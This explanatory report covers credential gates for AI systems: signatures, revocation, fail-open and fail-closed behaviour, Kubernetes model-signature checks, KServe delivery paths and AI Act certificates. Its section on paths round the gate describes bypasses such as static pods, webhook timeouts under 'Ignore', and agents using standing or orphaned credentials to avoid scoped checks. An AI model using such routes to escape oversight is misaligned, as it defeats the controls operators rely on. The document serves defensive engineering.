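# Enforcing AI credentials at deployment, startup and access, and refusing to run when the check fails

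## What an AI credential is and how a gate checks it

An AI credential is a signed statement about an AI system, an agent, a machine or a deployment, in a form that another party can verify. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for example by running commands, calling online services or changing files. The issuer signs the credential, and a gate is the component that checks it and can block whatever follows. Most of the technology is decades old. X.509, the certificate format behind secure websites, first appeared in 1988, according to the Internet standard for its use, *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008). Applying this technology to AI is recent and unsettled. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still asking how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether to tie an agent's identity to particular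 hardware or software (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). In October it published ten design tenets for agent identity. NIST concedes that today's standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

When an engineer asks a Kubernetes cluster to start a server that answers queries with a machine-learning model, a gate can check the model's signature first. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. It starts them in pods, each made of one or more containers. The model's files sit on shared storage beside a signature file. Before the server's container can start, a small helper container reads the files and checks that the signature matches them and comes from the signer the cluster's operators named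 in advance. If someone has altered the files since they were signed, the check fails, the helper exits with an error, and the server never starts. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, describes this mechanism in *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* and released it as alpha software. Red Hat lists the tool in its software catalogue.

The helper compared files with a signature without running the model, so a model that someone had trained to do harm and then properly signed would still have started.

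### Identity, integrity, state and permission

A credential can assert four quite different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from taking one for another.

The most familiar claim is about identity, that a key belongs to a particular person, company or agent. An ordinary certificate does this by tying a public key to a named subject. An integrity claim is that a file contains the exact bytes the signer signed, as in the model signature above.

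A credential about a machine's state is an attestation, signed evidence from hardware about what hardware and software is running. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for agent login that has not been fully implemented, sorts this evidence into four levels. At the lowest level, the agent's keys are stored in ordinary software. The highest level requires a protected region of the processor that stores the keys and isolates the agent's code, and the hardware must also have measured the program that launches the agent. A service can then require a minimum level for a risky operation without having to understand every chip vendor's format.

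The last kind of credential is permission to operate. In Ganesan's design, a human approver signs a "mandate" that lists the services an agent may use, the actions it may take there, the actions that need fresh human approval, and an expiry date.

None of these claims implies another. An agent with a valid identity may have no permission to touch a database, and an untampered model may be running on a compromised machine. Some designs therefore tie several claims together. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes short-lived agent identities bound to claims such as the signature of the agent's current code and model. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) puts a hash of the agent's skills (a short fingerprint computed from their description) into the agent's certificate. If someone gives the agent a new skill, the hash no longer matches and the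 gate denies access until an issuer signs a new certificate.

### Signatures, chains, dates, revocation and possession

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The issuer keeps the private key secret and shares the public one. To sign, the issuer computes a hash of the content and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content, and the check fails if even one byte has changed.

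The gate must also check whose public key it is using. It starts with a small number of keys that its operators chose to trust, called trust anchors. Choosing them is a matter of policy, and cryptography cannot correct a bad choice. A certificate is a signed statement that another key belongs to a particular party, which may then sign certificates itself. The gate follows this chain from an anchor to the credential it is checking. In the standard that Cooper edited, the anchor must have issued the first certificate, the subject of each certificate must be the issuer of the next, and every certificate in the chain must have been valid at the time in question.

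Each certificate carries a validity period, whose start and end dates the issuer signs along with everything else. The facts often change before the end date, for example when an employee leaves or a private key leaks. The issuer then revokes the credential, meaning it withdraws it early. In the older method, the issuer publishes a signed list of revoked serial numbers at intervals, say hourly, daily or weekly, and the gate looks for the credential on a recent copy. In the newer method, the gate queries an online service during the check. One of the two is necessary because the signature and expiry date were fixed on the day of issue. *Provable Authority* (2026) makes this point in a protocol for verifying authority, stating that a signature and expiry date establish that someone issued the credential, that nobody has altered it and that its dates are good, but not whether the issuer has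 since withdrawn it.

Anyone can copy a credential, because it is data, so a careful gate also requires proof that the presenter holds the matching private key. The gate sends a fresh random number, the presenter signs it, and the gate checks the result against the public key named in the credential. Many everyday credentials lack this step. A bearer token works for whoever presents it, and NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, points out that static API keys (fixed passwords for programs) do not prove identity. These keys are also common. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface. Of these, 88% require credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth, a standard for delegating limited access.

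### The rule

Put together, these parts give one rule. Let c be the credential, o the object presenting it or described by it, r the request and t the current time:

admit(c, o, r, t) = signature(c) ∧ in-time(c, t) ∧ not-revoked(c, t) ∧ bound(c, o) ∧ covers(c, r)

The gate admits a request only if the credential's signature verifies up to a trust anchor, the current time falls within its validity period, the issuer has not revoked it, it is bound to the object being checked, and its scope covers the request. Binding ties a credential to the exact key, file, machine or action it concerns. The gate checks binding by recomputing the hash for a model file and by running a random-number challenge for an agent. Scope is the set of operations, resources and conditions that the credential permits.

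Published checks mostly elaborate on this. The core of Cooper's procedure tests the signature, time, revocation status and issuer name for every certificate in the chain. Ganesan's has nine steps, one of which checks that a counter has risen since the last use. If it hasn't, that suggests somebody has cloned the key. In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, He and Yu (2026) describe a prototype gate for agents that change cloud infrastructure, which requires eight conditions to hold at once. The additions include that nobody has used the certificate before and that the infrastructure has not changed materially since approval.

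The order of the conditions does not affect the verdict, but it matters to whoever has to diagnose a refusal. He and Yu's gate signs a record of which check failed.

The formula is limited because it takes only a single request r. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* that a series of individually authorised steps can add up to an outcome that no single decision approved. A gate that applies the rule correctly to each step will still admit the whole series.

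### Valid, invalid and unknown

The formula has three possible results, because a gate sometimes cannot evaluate a condition. The credential is valid only if all five conditions are true. It is invalid if any condition is false, even if the gate cannot evaluate the others, so an expired credential is invalid even while the revocation service is down. If no condition is false but the gate cannot evaluate one or more of them, the result is unknown. Cooper's procedure for revocation lists includes this third result, and may return the status UNDETERMINED after working through every list it can obtain.

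Fail-closed and fail-open gates both admit valid credentials and refuse invalid ones. They differ only when they cannot complete the check, in which case a fail-closed gate refuses and a fail-open gate proceeds.

An invented credential makes this concrete. A company's security team issues it to an agent that installs models. It is good from 09:00 to 17:00 on one day, names the agent's public key, and permits installation on the test cluster. At 14:00 the agent presents it, signs the gate's random number and asks to install a model on the test cluster. Every condition holds and the gate admits the request. Now change one circumstance at a time:

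| What changes | Condition affected | Fail-closed gate | Fail-open gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits "test cluster" to "all clusters" in the credential | Signature: false | Refuses | Refuses |
| The agent asks at 17:20 | Time: false | Refuses | Refuses |
| The team revoked the credential at 11:00, after finding the agent's private key in a log file | Revocation: false | Refuses | Refuses |
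| Another program presents a copy without the private key | Binding: false | Refuses | Refuses |
| The agent asks to install on the production cluster | Scope: false | Refuses | Refuses |
| The revocation service does not answer | Revocation: unknown | Refuses | Admits |

A thief who took the leaked key from the log would pass the signature, time and binding checks, and would pass the scope check by asking only for the test cluster. Only revocation would stop the thief, but if the thief can also cut the gate off from the revocation service, a fail-open gate lets the thief in. This is one of the attacks that He and Yu design against. Their gate blocks every request while the service is unreachable, so an outage at the issuer also stops legitimate work.

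In Kubernetes, a single setting determines what happens when a check can't be completed. The cluster can call an outside service, a webhook, before it accepts a workload. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* documents a failure policy with two values, "Fail" (the default) and "Ignore", which applies when the call ends in an error or a timeout. A "not allowed" response from the webhook blocks the workload under either value. The timeout is ten seconds unless the operators set another figure between one and thirty, and after it passes the result counts as unknown. Kubernetes also counts the two kinds of refusal under separate labels, which is useful because refusals caused by bad signatures need a very different response from refusals caused by a crash of the checking service.

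*BVI* (2026), a design for verifying callers' identity claims on a telephone handset, treats an unresolvable revocation status as a separate state, outside its catalogue of attacks, and has the handset display it. It also distinguishes a revoked credential, which should be treated as hostile, from an expired one, which is more often an innocent lapse. The handset can show "status unknown" and let the user decide what to do, but a gate in front of a server has to either start the server or leave it off.

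A gate treats a credential's revocation status as unknown only once its revocation list is too old. Cooper's standard calls for a "suitably recent" list and leaves the meaning of that phrase to local policy. Suppose a gate accepts lists up to a day old and fetched one this morning. If the revocation service goes down at noon, the gate will keep returning "not revoked" until tomorrow morning. Its operators may truthfully describe it as fail-closed, yet it can still admit a credential that the issuer withdrew hours ago. The longest time a gate can keep admitting a withdrawn credential is the revocation lag, which depends on the issuer's schedule and how old a list the gate accepts. *Provable Authority* would give each piece of evidence its own maximum age, set partly by the risk of the transaction. That seems right, because a stale list does little harm when an agent reads a public page but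 can do a great deal when it moves money.

### Deployment, startup and access

Gates sit at three boundaries. The deployment gate is where infrastructure admits or rejects a system. Kubernetes does this through admission control, which checks a workload before the cluster accepts it. The startup gate comes after the cluster has accepted a system but before the system starts running. The access gate applies when a running system requests a resource, such as a database, a payment service or another agent.

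The model server from the beginning of this section involves both deployment and startup. When the engineer creates the pod, a webhook only inserts the helper container, and the refusal comes at startup. Sigstore's developers want to move the verification earlier, so that a cluster would reject an unsigned or altered model before admitting the pod.

An early gate stops a bad system before it touches anything, but it has little information to check. At deployment there is only a description of the workload and perhaps a file to hash, and nobody can yet list the requests an agent will make next week. A gate at the access boundary can check the actual request, but it has to run repeatedly.

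The boundaries also differ in how long a verdict has to last. The time-of-check gap is the interval between a check and the use it permits, during which the facts can change. A model server that passes its signature check on Monday keeps running if the signer revokes the signature on Tuesday, because the helper runs only when Kubernetes creates the pod. In He and Yu's example from the access boundary, an agent obtains approval to open a network port to a range of addresses, but someone decommissions that part of the network before the agent acts. The approval is genuine but no longer matches the network, so their gate compares the live state with the approved one just before it executes the change. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise wants gates to validate an agent's identity and claims at every critical operation. Such measures shorten the gap between the last check and the act but cannot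 eliminate it.

### Paths round the gate

A gate checks only the requests that reach it. If another path leads to the same resource, even the strictest rule at the gate cannot guarantee that every request for that resource has been checked.

The Kubernetes documentation describes several such paths. Each machine in a cluster runs an agent, the kubelet, which can start pods directly from files in a local directory. If one of these "static" pods fails admission control, the kubelet does not register it with the cluster's central server but still runs it. Anyone who can write to that directory can therefore run a workload that the gate has refused. Direct calls to the kubelet, or to the database that stores the cluster's state, also skip admission control, and the Kubernetes audit log does not record them.

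The gate's own configuration is another weak point. Admission policies are normally objects inside the cluster, so they have no effect until someone creates them, and a user with enough privileges can delete them. Kubernetes (2026) introduced an alpha feature in version 1.36 that loads policies from disk before the central server accepts any request. If one of those files is invalid at startup, the server does not start. If a file becomes invalid later, the server keeps the last good version and logs the error. Policies loaded this way apply from the first request, and a user who has only the cluster's interface cannot change or delete them, though anyone who can write to the disk still can.

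Other gaps are deliberate. Sigstore's tool checks only pods that carry a particular label when someone creates them, so if an engineer forgets the label, the model runs unchecked. The Kubernetes documentation shows how to exempt users with an emergency "breakglass" permission from a check. This is reasonable, but it gives attackers a reason to steal that permission.

Agents usually get around a gate by using a second credential. If an agent holds a standing cloud password alongside its scoped certificate, it can call the cloud service directly, bypassing the gate. He and Yu therefore attach two conditions to their guarantee: no agent may hold standing credentials that can change production systems, and the cloud platform itself must reject changes from any identity other than the gate's and the temporary ones the gate issues. Careful configuration alone is not enough to meet these conditions,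 because, as NIST warns in its post, even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain privileges.

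## A proposed certificate that permits an AI system to operate

Ganesan's mandate lets one agent take listed actions at listed services. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a much broader permission, a signed certificate that allows a whole AI system to operate in a particular setting, for a particular purpose, under a particular jurisdiction's rules. Unlike a chip licence or an approval of one proposed action, it would cover everything the system does within that scope until the certificate expires. Saparning models it on the airworthiness certificate. He argues that aviation regulators require more than a report on an aircraft's risks, while a hospital can install AI on the basis of little more than the vendor's assurances and an informal audit.

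### From a deployment to five scores

The decision rests on what Saparning calls the AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS). It starts by describing the deployment as a tuple, an ordered list, with six entries:

S = (M, D, A, H, C, U)

M is the model, D the data for training and operation, A the actions the system can take, H the part people play in its decisions, C the technical controls, including shutdown, and U the intended use.

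For example, a hospital in the EU might want software to warn nurses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. M is one version of the model. D is past patient records plus a live feed of vital signs and laboratory results. A is permission to send alerts and draft orders for blood tests, H is the requirement that a nurse confirm each order, C is a log and an off switch, and U is use on adult wards. If the hospital later lets the same model place orders by itself, A and H change, and the deployment needs a new decision. This is the paper's most useful idea, because the model's signature would be the same in both cases.

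Each deployment then receives five scores from 0 to 100, each with a confidence interval. Risk is the expected probability and severity of harm. Alignment is how well the system's behaviour fits human goals, professional norms and regulation. Externality is the size of its effects on third parties, including discrimination, lost jobs and geopolitical consequences. Control is how reliably humans can override the system or shut it down. Auditability is the completeness and integrity of the logs and records.

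Saparning derives the scores from "standardised test suites" and verifiable evidence, but names no suite and gives no formula. This gap is worst for Externality, because the score depends on how much discrimination is as bad as a given amount of unemployment, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about that.

Before any scoring, the ADAS software checks that all the evidence the policy requires is present, correctly hashed and consistent. If any evidence is missing, the policy determines whether the software denies the application or sends it to a human reviewer.

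### The threshold rule

Saparning gives the rule as:

Authorise(S, J, U) = APPROVED if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ(J, U), otherwise DENIED

J is the jurisdiction, U now stands for the domain, such as healthcare, and τ is the set of thresholds that apply there. R, A, E, C and T are the five scores in the order above, so A and C have different meanings here than in the tuple. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also exceed that score's threshold.

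Here are invented results for the sepsis software, on the assumption that a higher score is always better:

| Dimension | Score | Confidence interval | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 88 | 83–92 | 80 |
| Alignment | 85 | 81–89 | 75 |
| Externality | 80 | 74–85 | 70 |
| Control | 91 | 87–95 | 85 |
| Auditability | 78 | 74–82 | 70 |

Every score, and the lower end of every interval, clears its threshold, so the hospital gets its approval. If the testers had run fewer shutdown trials and the interval for Control had widened to 83–95, the software would have failed, even with a Control score of 91 and perfect scores everywhere else. Saparning's rule is deliberately strict, just as a regulator can ground a mechanically sound aircraft because its paperwork is deficient.

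The formula as printed gives a different answer. It compares the lowest of the five scores, 78, with τ, a list of five thresholds. The 78 would have to meet every threshold, including the 85 for Control, so the hospital would be refused. Saparning's prose makes clear that each score must meet only its own threshold, so this is a notation error, but code that copied the formula would reject systems that the policy allows.

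The formula also gives only two results, while the text lists three: approved, approved with conditions, and denied. A condition might be extra logging, a mandatory human veto or an earlier reassessment. Saparning does not explain which scores lead to conditional approval. He also allows policies to use other rules. A policy for national security systems can put Control and Auditability above everything else, and one for low-risk office software can use a weighted combination, in which a good score makes up for a poor one.

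### Two scores that point the wrong way

In the table, a high Risk score counts as good. Saparning's definition implies the opposite, since he defines Risk as expected harm and Externality as the magnitude of impacts on others. Suppose the assessors put the sepsis software's expected harm at 12 out of 100. Under his definition, R is 12, which is below the threshold of 80, so the rule would refuse the software, while software with an expected harm of 95 would pass.

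Anyone applying the rule therefore has to invert these two scores, for instance by subtracting the harm from 100, which gives the 88 in the table. Saparning never does this, either in the definitions or in the two places where he states the rule. The best hint that he intends it is in a later passage on EU law, where he mentions events that "degrade a system's Risk or Auditability score below statutory thresholds". That makes sense only if a high Risk score means low risk.

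The intention is fairly clear and the problem is easy to fix, but the choice of fix can change the result. Suppose the expected harm is 15, with an interval from 8 to 25. One developer subtracts from 100 and gets a score of 85, with an interval from 75 to 92. The lower end is below the threshold of 80, so the software fails. Another developer keeps the harm figure and requires it to be at most 20. If this developer still tests the lower end of the interval, as the paper instructs, they test 8, the most optimistic estimate, and the software passes. Saparning hopes that countries will eventually recognise each other's certificates, which would be hard if the same evidence could produce opposite verdicts.

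### What infrastructure could read

ADAS issues a signed certificate for an approved deployment. The certificate contains the deployment's identifier and operational scope, the policy version, the outcome with any conditions, an expiry date, a revocation status, and the hash of an audit package. The audit package is the full record of the decision: the deployment description, the evidence list, the test results, the five scores, and the verdict.

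A gate could read such a document and check its signature, dates and scope. Revocation is harder to check, because the status field inside the certificate does not show a later withdrawal. Saparning therefore provides online interfaces and transparency logs, which are public records that outsiders can check for tampering. He does not specify how recent the revocation information must be, or what a gate should do when it cannot get any. During a network fault at night, a fail-closed gate might switch off a working sepsis alarm, while a fail-open gate might keep one running after its certificate was withdrawn.

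The binding between the certificate and the running system is even weaker. The certificate is tied to a package of documents about the system, and none of the listed fields is a hash of the model's files or a public key for the machine. If a supplier installed a newer model under the same deployment identifier, every field would still pass the check. Adding a hash of the model, like the skills hash in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, would be simple.

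Saparning also expects too much of hashes when he claims that a mismatch will expose fake audits. A mismatch exposes a change made after hashing, so if an auditor invents the results beforehand, the hash will still match. He himself complains that vendors often select their own auditors.

Saparning uses the phrase "hard deployment gates" to mean that unsafe systems could not legally enter critical infrastructure. He describes no component that intercepts a program before it starts, and he reports no prototype or trial.

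### Who notices drift, and what stops the system

Saparning's boldest claim is that a system which drifts out of compliance "automatically becomes legally and economically non-operational". Suppose the hospital's laboratory replaces its blood analyser with one that reads slightly lower, and the software starts to miss cases of sepsis. The software stops only after someone notices the missed cases, an assessor recalculates the Risk score, someone with authority revokes the certificate and publishes the revocation, and something at the hospital reads the notice and halts the program.

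Saparning specifies the publication and lists grounds for revocation, such as serious incidents, inaccurate evidence, changes beyond the approved scope and new thresholds. He says much less about how these problems would be detected. He includes monitoring plans in the typical evidence but assigns nobody to carry them out or to rescore the system. He writes that a fall below a threshold suspends the authorisation automatically, but a score cannot fall until somebody recalculates it. The hospital and the vendor are best placed to notice the missed cases, and both stand to lose by reporting them. Expiry is the only safeguard that works without detection, and he proposes no maximum term.

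Nothing in the design carries out the last step either. The tuple includes a shutdown mechanism that the hospital can use, but Saparning does not connect it to the certificate's status. He relies mainly on insurers. An operator that keeps running a revoked system would lose its liability cover and be in breach of contract. These penalties could give a hospital manager a strong reason to switch off the software, which would otherwise keep running.

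Saparning would also let insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators each terminate an authorisation. This should speed up withdrawal, but it would give an insurer considerable power over a clinical system, for example during a dispute about premiums. He describes no way to appeal.

### Certificates under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, already provides for certificates. Notified bodies, which are organisations that national authorities designate to assess products, issue them. Under *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, many high-risk systems never need one. Annex III lists eight categories of high-risk uses. Among these, only biometric systems can require a notified body, and their providers may assess themselves if they have fully applied the official standards or specifications. Providers in the other seven categories,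 which include AI for the administration of justice, always assess themselves.

Annex I covers AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, confirms that providers of this AI follow the procedure in the relevant product law. The sepsis software would need a notified body if medical-device law required one.

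The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates to five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems, renewable after a reassessment. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider fixes it by a deadline. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal.

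The Act is also more specific than Saparning about who should monitor a certified system. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the procedure for biometric systems, a provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance. The body also audits the provider periodically and may retest the system, and the Omnibus extends these audits to Annex I products. But a new blood analyser is not a change to the AI system, so the provider might have nothing to report. An audit or the provider's own monitoring would have to catch the missed cases, possibly months later.

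Most of this has not taken effect yet. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If one unit is sold in time, later units of the same model are also exempt. A sepsis product first sold in July 2028 and never redesigned could therefore go into a private hospital in 2035 without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although medical-device law would still apply. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

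Prospective issuers are also still preparing. The British Standards Institution launched its assessment of biometric AI as a pilot in October 2026 because it was not yet a notified body under the Act and could not issue formal certificates, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

Article 44 and Annex VII provide no technical means of stopping a system whose certificate has been withdrawn, and they don't require a status service that a hospital's server could query. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies* explains that the notified body must inform the national authority that oversees it. Pressure on the operator comes through legal orders and fines. The Commission's AI Office, for example, can order the providers it supervises to take corrective action and impose penalties of up to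 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day they fail to comply. It mainly supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and very large online platforms and search engines, so the sepsis software would normally fall to national authorities.

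## Checking a model's signature before it is served

A signature on a model's files is a much narrower credential than Saparning's certificate. It ties an exact set of files to a signer but doesn't limit where the model may be run or for what purpose. Its advantage is that the software to check it already exists, so a cluster can refuse to start a server if the signature is bad. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI).

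### One signature for a whole directory

A large model is usually a directory of files. The weights, which are the numbers learned in training, can fill many files. The directory also contains configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model works with. If the publisher signed each file separately, users would have to fetch and check many signatures, and a mix of files from two different releases could still pass.

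*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that needs only one signature for all of a model's files. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which develops security tools for open-source software. The signing tool hashes every file and lists each hash beside the file's path in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves it with the signature in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter or repackage the model.

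manifest = {(path₁, hash₁), (path₂, hash₂), …, (pathₙ, hashₙ)}

accept = signature over the manifest is valid ∧ signer is the pinned identity ∧ recomputed manifest = signed manifest

According to Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for its build of the signing tool, the tool first verifies the signature, then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the hashes in the signed manifest. If an attacker alters even one weight, that file's hash no longer matches the manifest, and editing the manifest to match invalidates the signature.

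The middle condition is the easiest to neglect. Anyone, including an attacker, can sign a model and produce a valid signature. Whoever sets up the check must therefore pin an identity by naming the signer they expect. The tool has default settings for signing but none for verification, because no default signer would make sense.

Publishers can sign a model with an ordinary key pair, a company certificate, or a "keyless" method that doesn't require them to keep a key. In the keyless method, the publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Whoever checks the signature specifies both the account and the login provider. The account can belong to an automated workflow, which is often better than an employee's email address because it ties the signature to a particular build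 process.

The certificate will have expired long before anyone serves the model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the method handles this by recording the signature and the certificate in a public log that nobody can rewrite. The publisher uploads proof of the log entry along with the model, so users can verify the signature at any later date. The time condition in the general rule for gates therefore applies when the model is signed, not when it is used. The signature itself never expires, and the format has no standard field for an expiry date or a later withdrawal of the model.

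The log also helps a publisher spot signatures that someone else, such as a rogue insider, has made in its name, but only if somebody at the publisher monitors the log.

The timing of the signature matters. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, signed models automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. This is convenient for authors, who keep their usual upload tools. But CoSAI points out that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, and a signature made at upload would cover the tampered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and adding another signature at publication.

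### From a pod label to a server that does not start

The gate in the report's opening example is Sigstore's model validation operator. (In Kubernetes, an "operator" is a program that manages part of a cluster.) An administrator first creates a configuration object that specifies the locations of the model and its signature file, and the signer's identity and login provider. To have a model server checked, an engineer adds a particular label to its pod.

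When the request to create the pod reaches the cluster's central server, a webhook checks for the label. If the label is there, the webhook adds the helper to the pod's description as an init container, which must succeed before Kubernetes starts the pod's main containers. The init container finds the configuration object in the pod's namespace, a named division of the cluster that often belongs to one team. It then opens the model and signature files and runs the signing tool's check. If the check fails, the model server doesn't start.

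Sigstore supports only one configuration object per namespace so far. A team that uses models from two publishers would have to split its namespace to pin a different signer for each.

Red Hat's *Release Notes* list the operator as part of its Trusted Artifact Signer product. Red Hat tells customers in its catalogue that only models with proven authenticity and integrity get into the cluster. That claim is too strong, because the cluster admits the pod before the check runs and never checks a pod without the label.

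An administrator can close this gap with a separate admission policy that rejects unlabelled model servers. Model servers are hard to recognise, though, because Kubernetes treats them like any other program. The simplest solution is probably to keep them in their own namespaces and require the label on every pod there.

### When the gate is unreachable

Because this webhook installs the check, its failure policy ("Fail" or "Ignore") also determines whether a pod can start without the check when the webhook is unreachable. If the webhook times out under "Ignore", the central server accepts the pod as the engineer wrote it, without the init container, and an altered model starts normally.

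This kind of failure does happen. Red Hat's *OpenShift 4*, a support article, reproduces log lines from March 2025 in which a webhook for Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, timed out after ten seconds and the server logged that it was "failing open". That webhook inserts a helper that fetches secrets, so a program that starts without it will probably break quickly and prompt someone to investigate. A model server works normally without its signature check, so the omission is much harder to notice.

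Once the init container is in the pod, an error in the check itself prevents the server from starting under either failure policy setting.

Official advice on the setting conflicts. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends "Ignore" for webhooks that modify pods, so that an outage doesn't block legitimate work, along with a second control that checks the finished pod. NVIDIA's documentation for its Dynamo model-serving software calls for "Fail" in every environment and allows "Ignore" only as a brief emergency measure.

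For a signature check, the second control matters more than the setting. It would reject any labelled pod that still lacked the init container after all the modifications. A webhook outage would then stop only new model servers. Kubernetes can evaluate a simple rule like this inside the central server, so it wouldn't depend on another service that might also be down. The rule would also catch cases where a later webhook overwrote the init container, which can happen because modifying webhooks run in no fixed order.

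The "Fail" setting can also keep the webhook from restarting. If the machine running the webhook breaks down, Kubernetes tries to start the webhook's pods elsewhere, but that request may need the webhook's approval. The Kubernetes documentation therefore recommends exempting the webhook's own namespace. Anyone who can create pods there can then run an unchecked model, so few people should have that access.

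### Four ways to deliver a model

Sigstore's operator is designed for models already on a mounted disk, but many servers download their model at startup. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) examines how this works in KServe, a widely used platform for serving models on Kubernetes. He compares four delivery paths and examines whether admission control can guarantee which bytes will arrive through each. He developed two of the paths and proposes his own integrity check, and he has published his data and test scripts.

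Three of the paths use a model packaged as a container image, the format in which Kubernetes normally receives programs. The fourth uses a model stored as loose files in cloud storage or on a model hub. The last column shows the status as of July 2026, when he wrote.

| Delivery path | What fetches the model | Can admission control fix the bytes? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in a second container beside the server ("modelcar") | Container runtime | Yes | Already in KServe |
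| Image mounted as a read-only disk ("oci+native") | Kubelet, through the container runtime | Yes | Merged into KServe |
| Image downloaded at startup ("oci+fetch") | KServe's storage initializer | No | Under review |
| Loose files from cloud storage or a model hub | KServe's storage initializer | No | Already in KServe |

A container image has a digest, which is a hash of its contents. If the pod's description names the digest, an admission controller can check the signature on that digest before the cluster accepts the pod. The container runtime, the software that fetches and runs images on each machine, will then accept only content with the same digest, even if the download happens an hour later. This guarantee is lost if the engineer refers to the image by a movable name such as "latest". Kliukovkin notes that today's image checkers need special configuration to check images mounted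 as disks.

On the other two paths, the storage initializer, an init container that KServe adds to the pod, downloads the model after the cluster has made every admission decision. At admission, the pod's description gives only the model's address. Suppose a gate checks a storage folder at 10:00 and finds a properly signed model. If an attacker replaces the files at 10:04 and the initializer downloads them at 10:05, the server gets the attacker's files. The gate could record the expected hash at 10:00, but no admission component has access to the downloaded files, so something on the download path would have to check them against that hash.

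This group includes oci+fetch, even though it handles container images, which have digests. KServe's own code fetches the image, so the digest protects the pod only if that code checks it.

Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer the paths that admission control can check, because servers can start much faster. Kliukovkin timed how long a new server took to make its first prediction, using test files of 2, 14 and 140 GB, the last about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. With the 140 GB image already on the machine, a server using oci+native was ready in 11.7 seconds. A server that downloaded loose files took 40.7 minutes, because it had to fetch them again at every start. The first start was slower with an image, taking about 76 minutes compared with 39 for loose files, because the runtime writes the image to disk and then unpacks it.

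The stored copy that speeds up later starts can also let a model start without a signature check. Some clusters verify image signatures on each machine when the runtime fetches an image. Kubernetes' 2023 post *Verifying Container Image Signatures Within CRI Runtimes* explains that the kubelet asks for an image only if the machine doesn't already have it. A team with no signature policy could therefore fetch an unsigned image, and a team with a strict policy could then start it on the same machine without a check. A check at admission avoids this because it happens whether or not the machine has a copy, although an attacker who takes over the admission controller can disable the check for the whole cluster.

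### KServe's proposed enforce and warn modes

Kliukovkin proposes checking downloaded files in the storage initializer, because it is the only part of KServe that handles every downloaded byte. KServe already uses the initializer to decrypt models inside protected hardware. The person who configures the server could pin the digest of the model's file list, require a signature from a named signer, or do both. Signatures would use the OpenSSF format.

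In enforce mode, the initializer exits with an error if the check fails, and the server never starts. The same happens if the signature file is missing, the checking software crashes or the initializer cannot reach the source of its trusted keys. This strictness is necessary because the design assumes that an attacker may control the storage. Such an attacker could alter the model and delete its signature file, and the server would load the altered model if the initializer accepted models without signatures.

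In enforce mode, the attacker can also keep the server from starting by deleting that one file, a drawback Kliukovkin openly accepts. An attacker who controls the storage could delete the model anyway, so enforce mode gives them very little new power.

In warn mode, the server starts even if the check fails, and KServe records the failure in the server's status, an event and a metric. Kliukovkin says this mode provides no integrity guarantee and intends it for a limited period, while a company finds out which existing models lack signatures. A central team could set the mode for the whole cluster and tighten it one namespace at a time. Only people with cluster-wide permissions could change a namespace's setting, because otherwise a team in a hurry could quietly weaken its own checks.

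In July 2026, the whole integrity design, including digest pinning, signature checks and both modes, was still a proposal that could change, and none of it was in KServe. The proposal also leaves checks on oci+fetch for later, although no admission check can protect that path. A company that downloaded loose files through KServe had to arrange its own verification.

### What the check costs

Engineers may object that hashing 140 GB at every start is too slow. To test this, Kliukovkin compared downloading files with no hashing, with hashing as they arrived, and with hashing in a separate pass afterwards.

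| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during download | 190.4 s (+0.05%) | 2,219.8 s (under 0.1% difference) |
| Hash after download | 203.6 s (+7.0%) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

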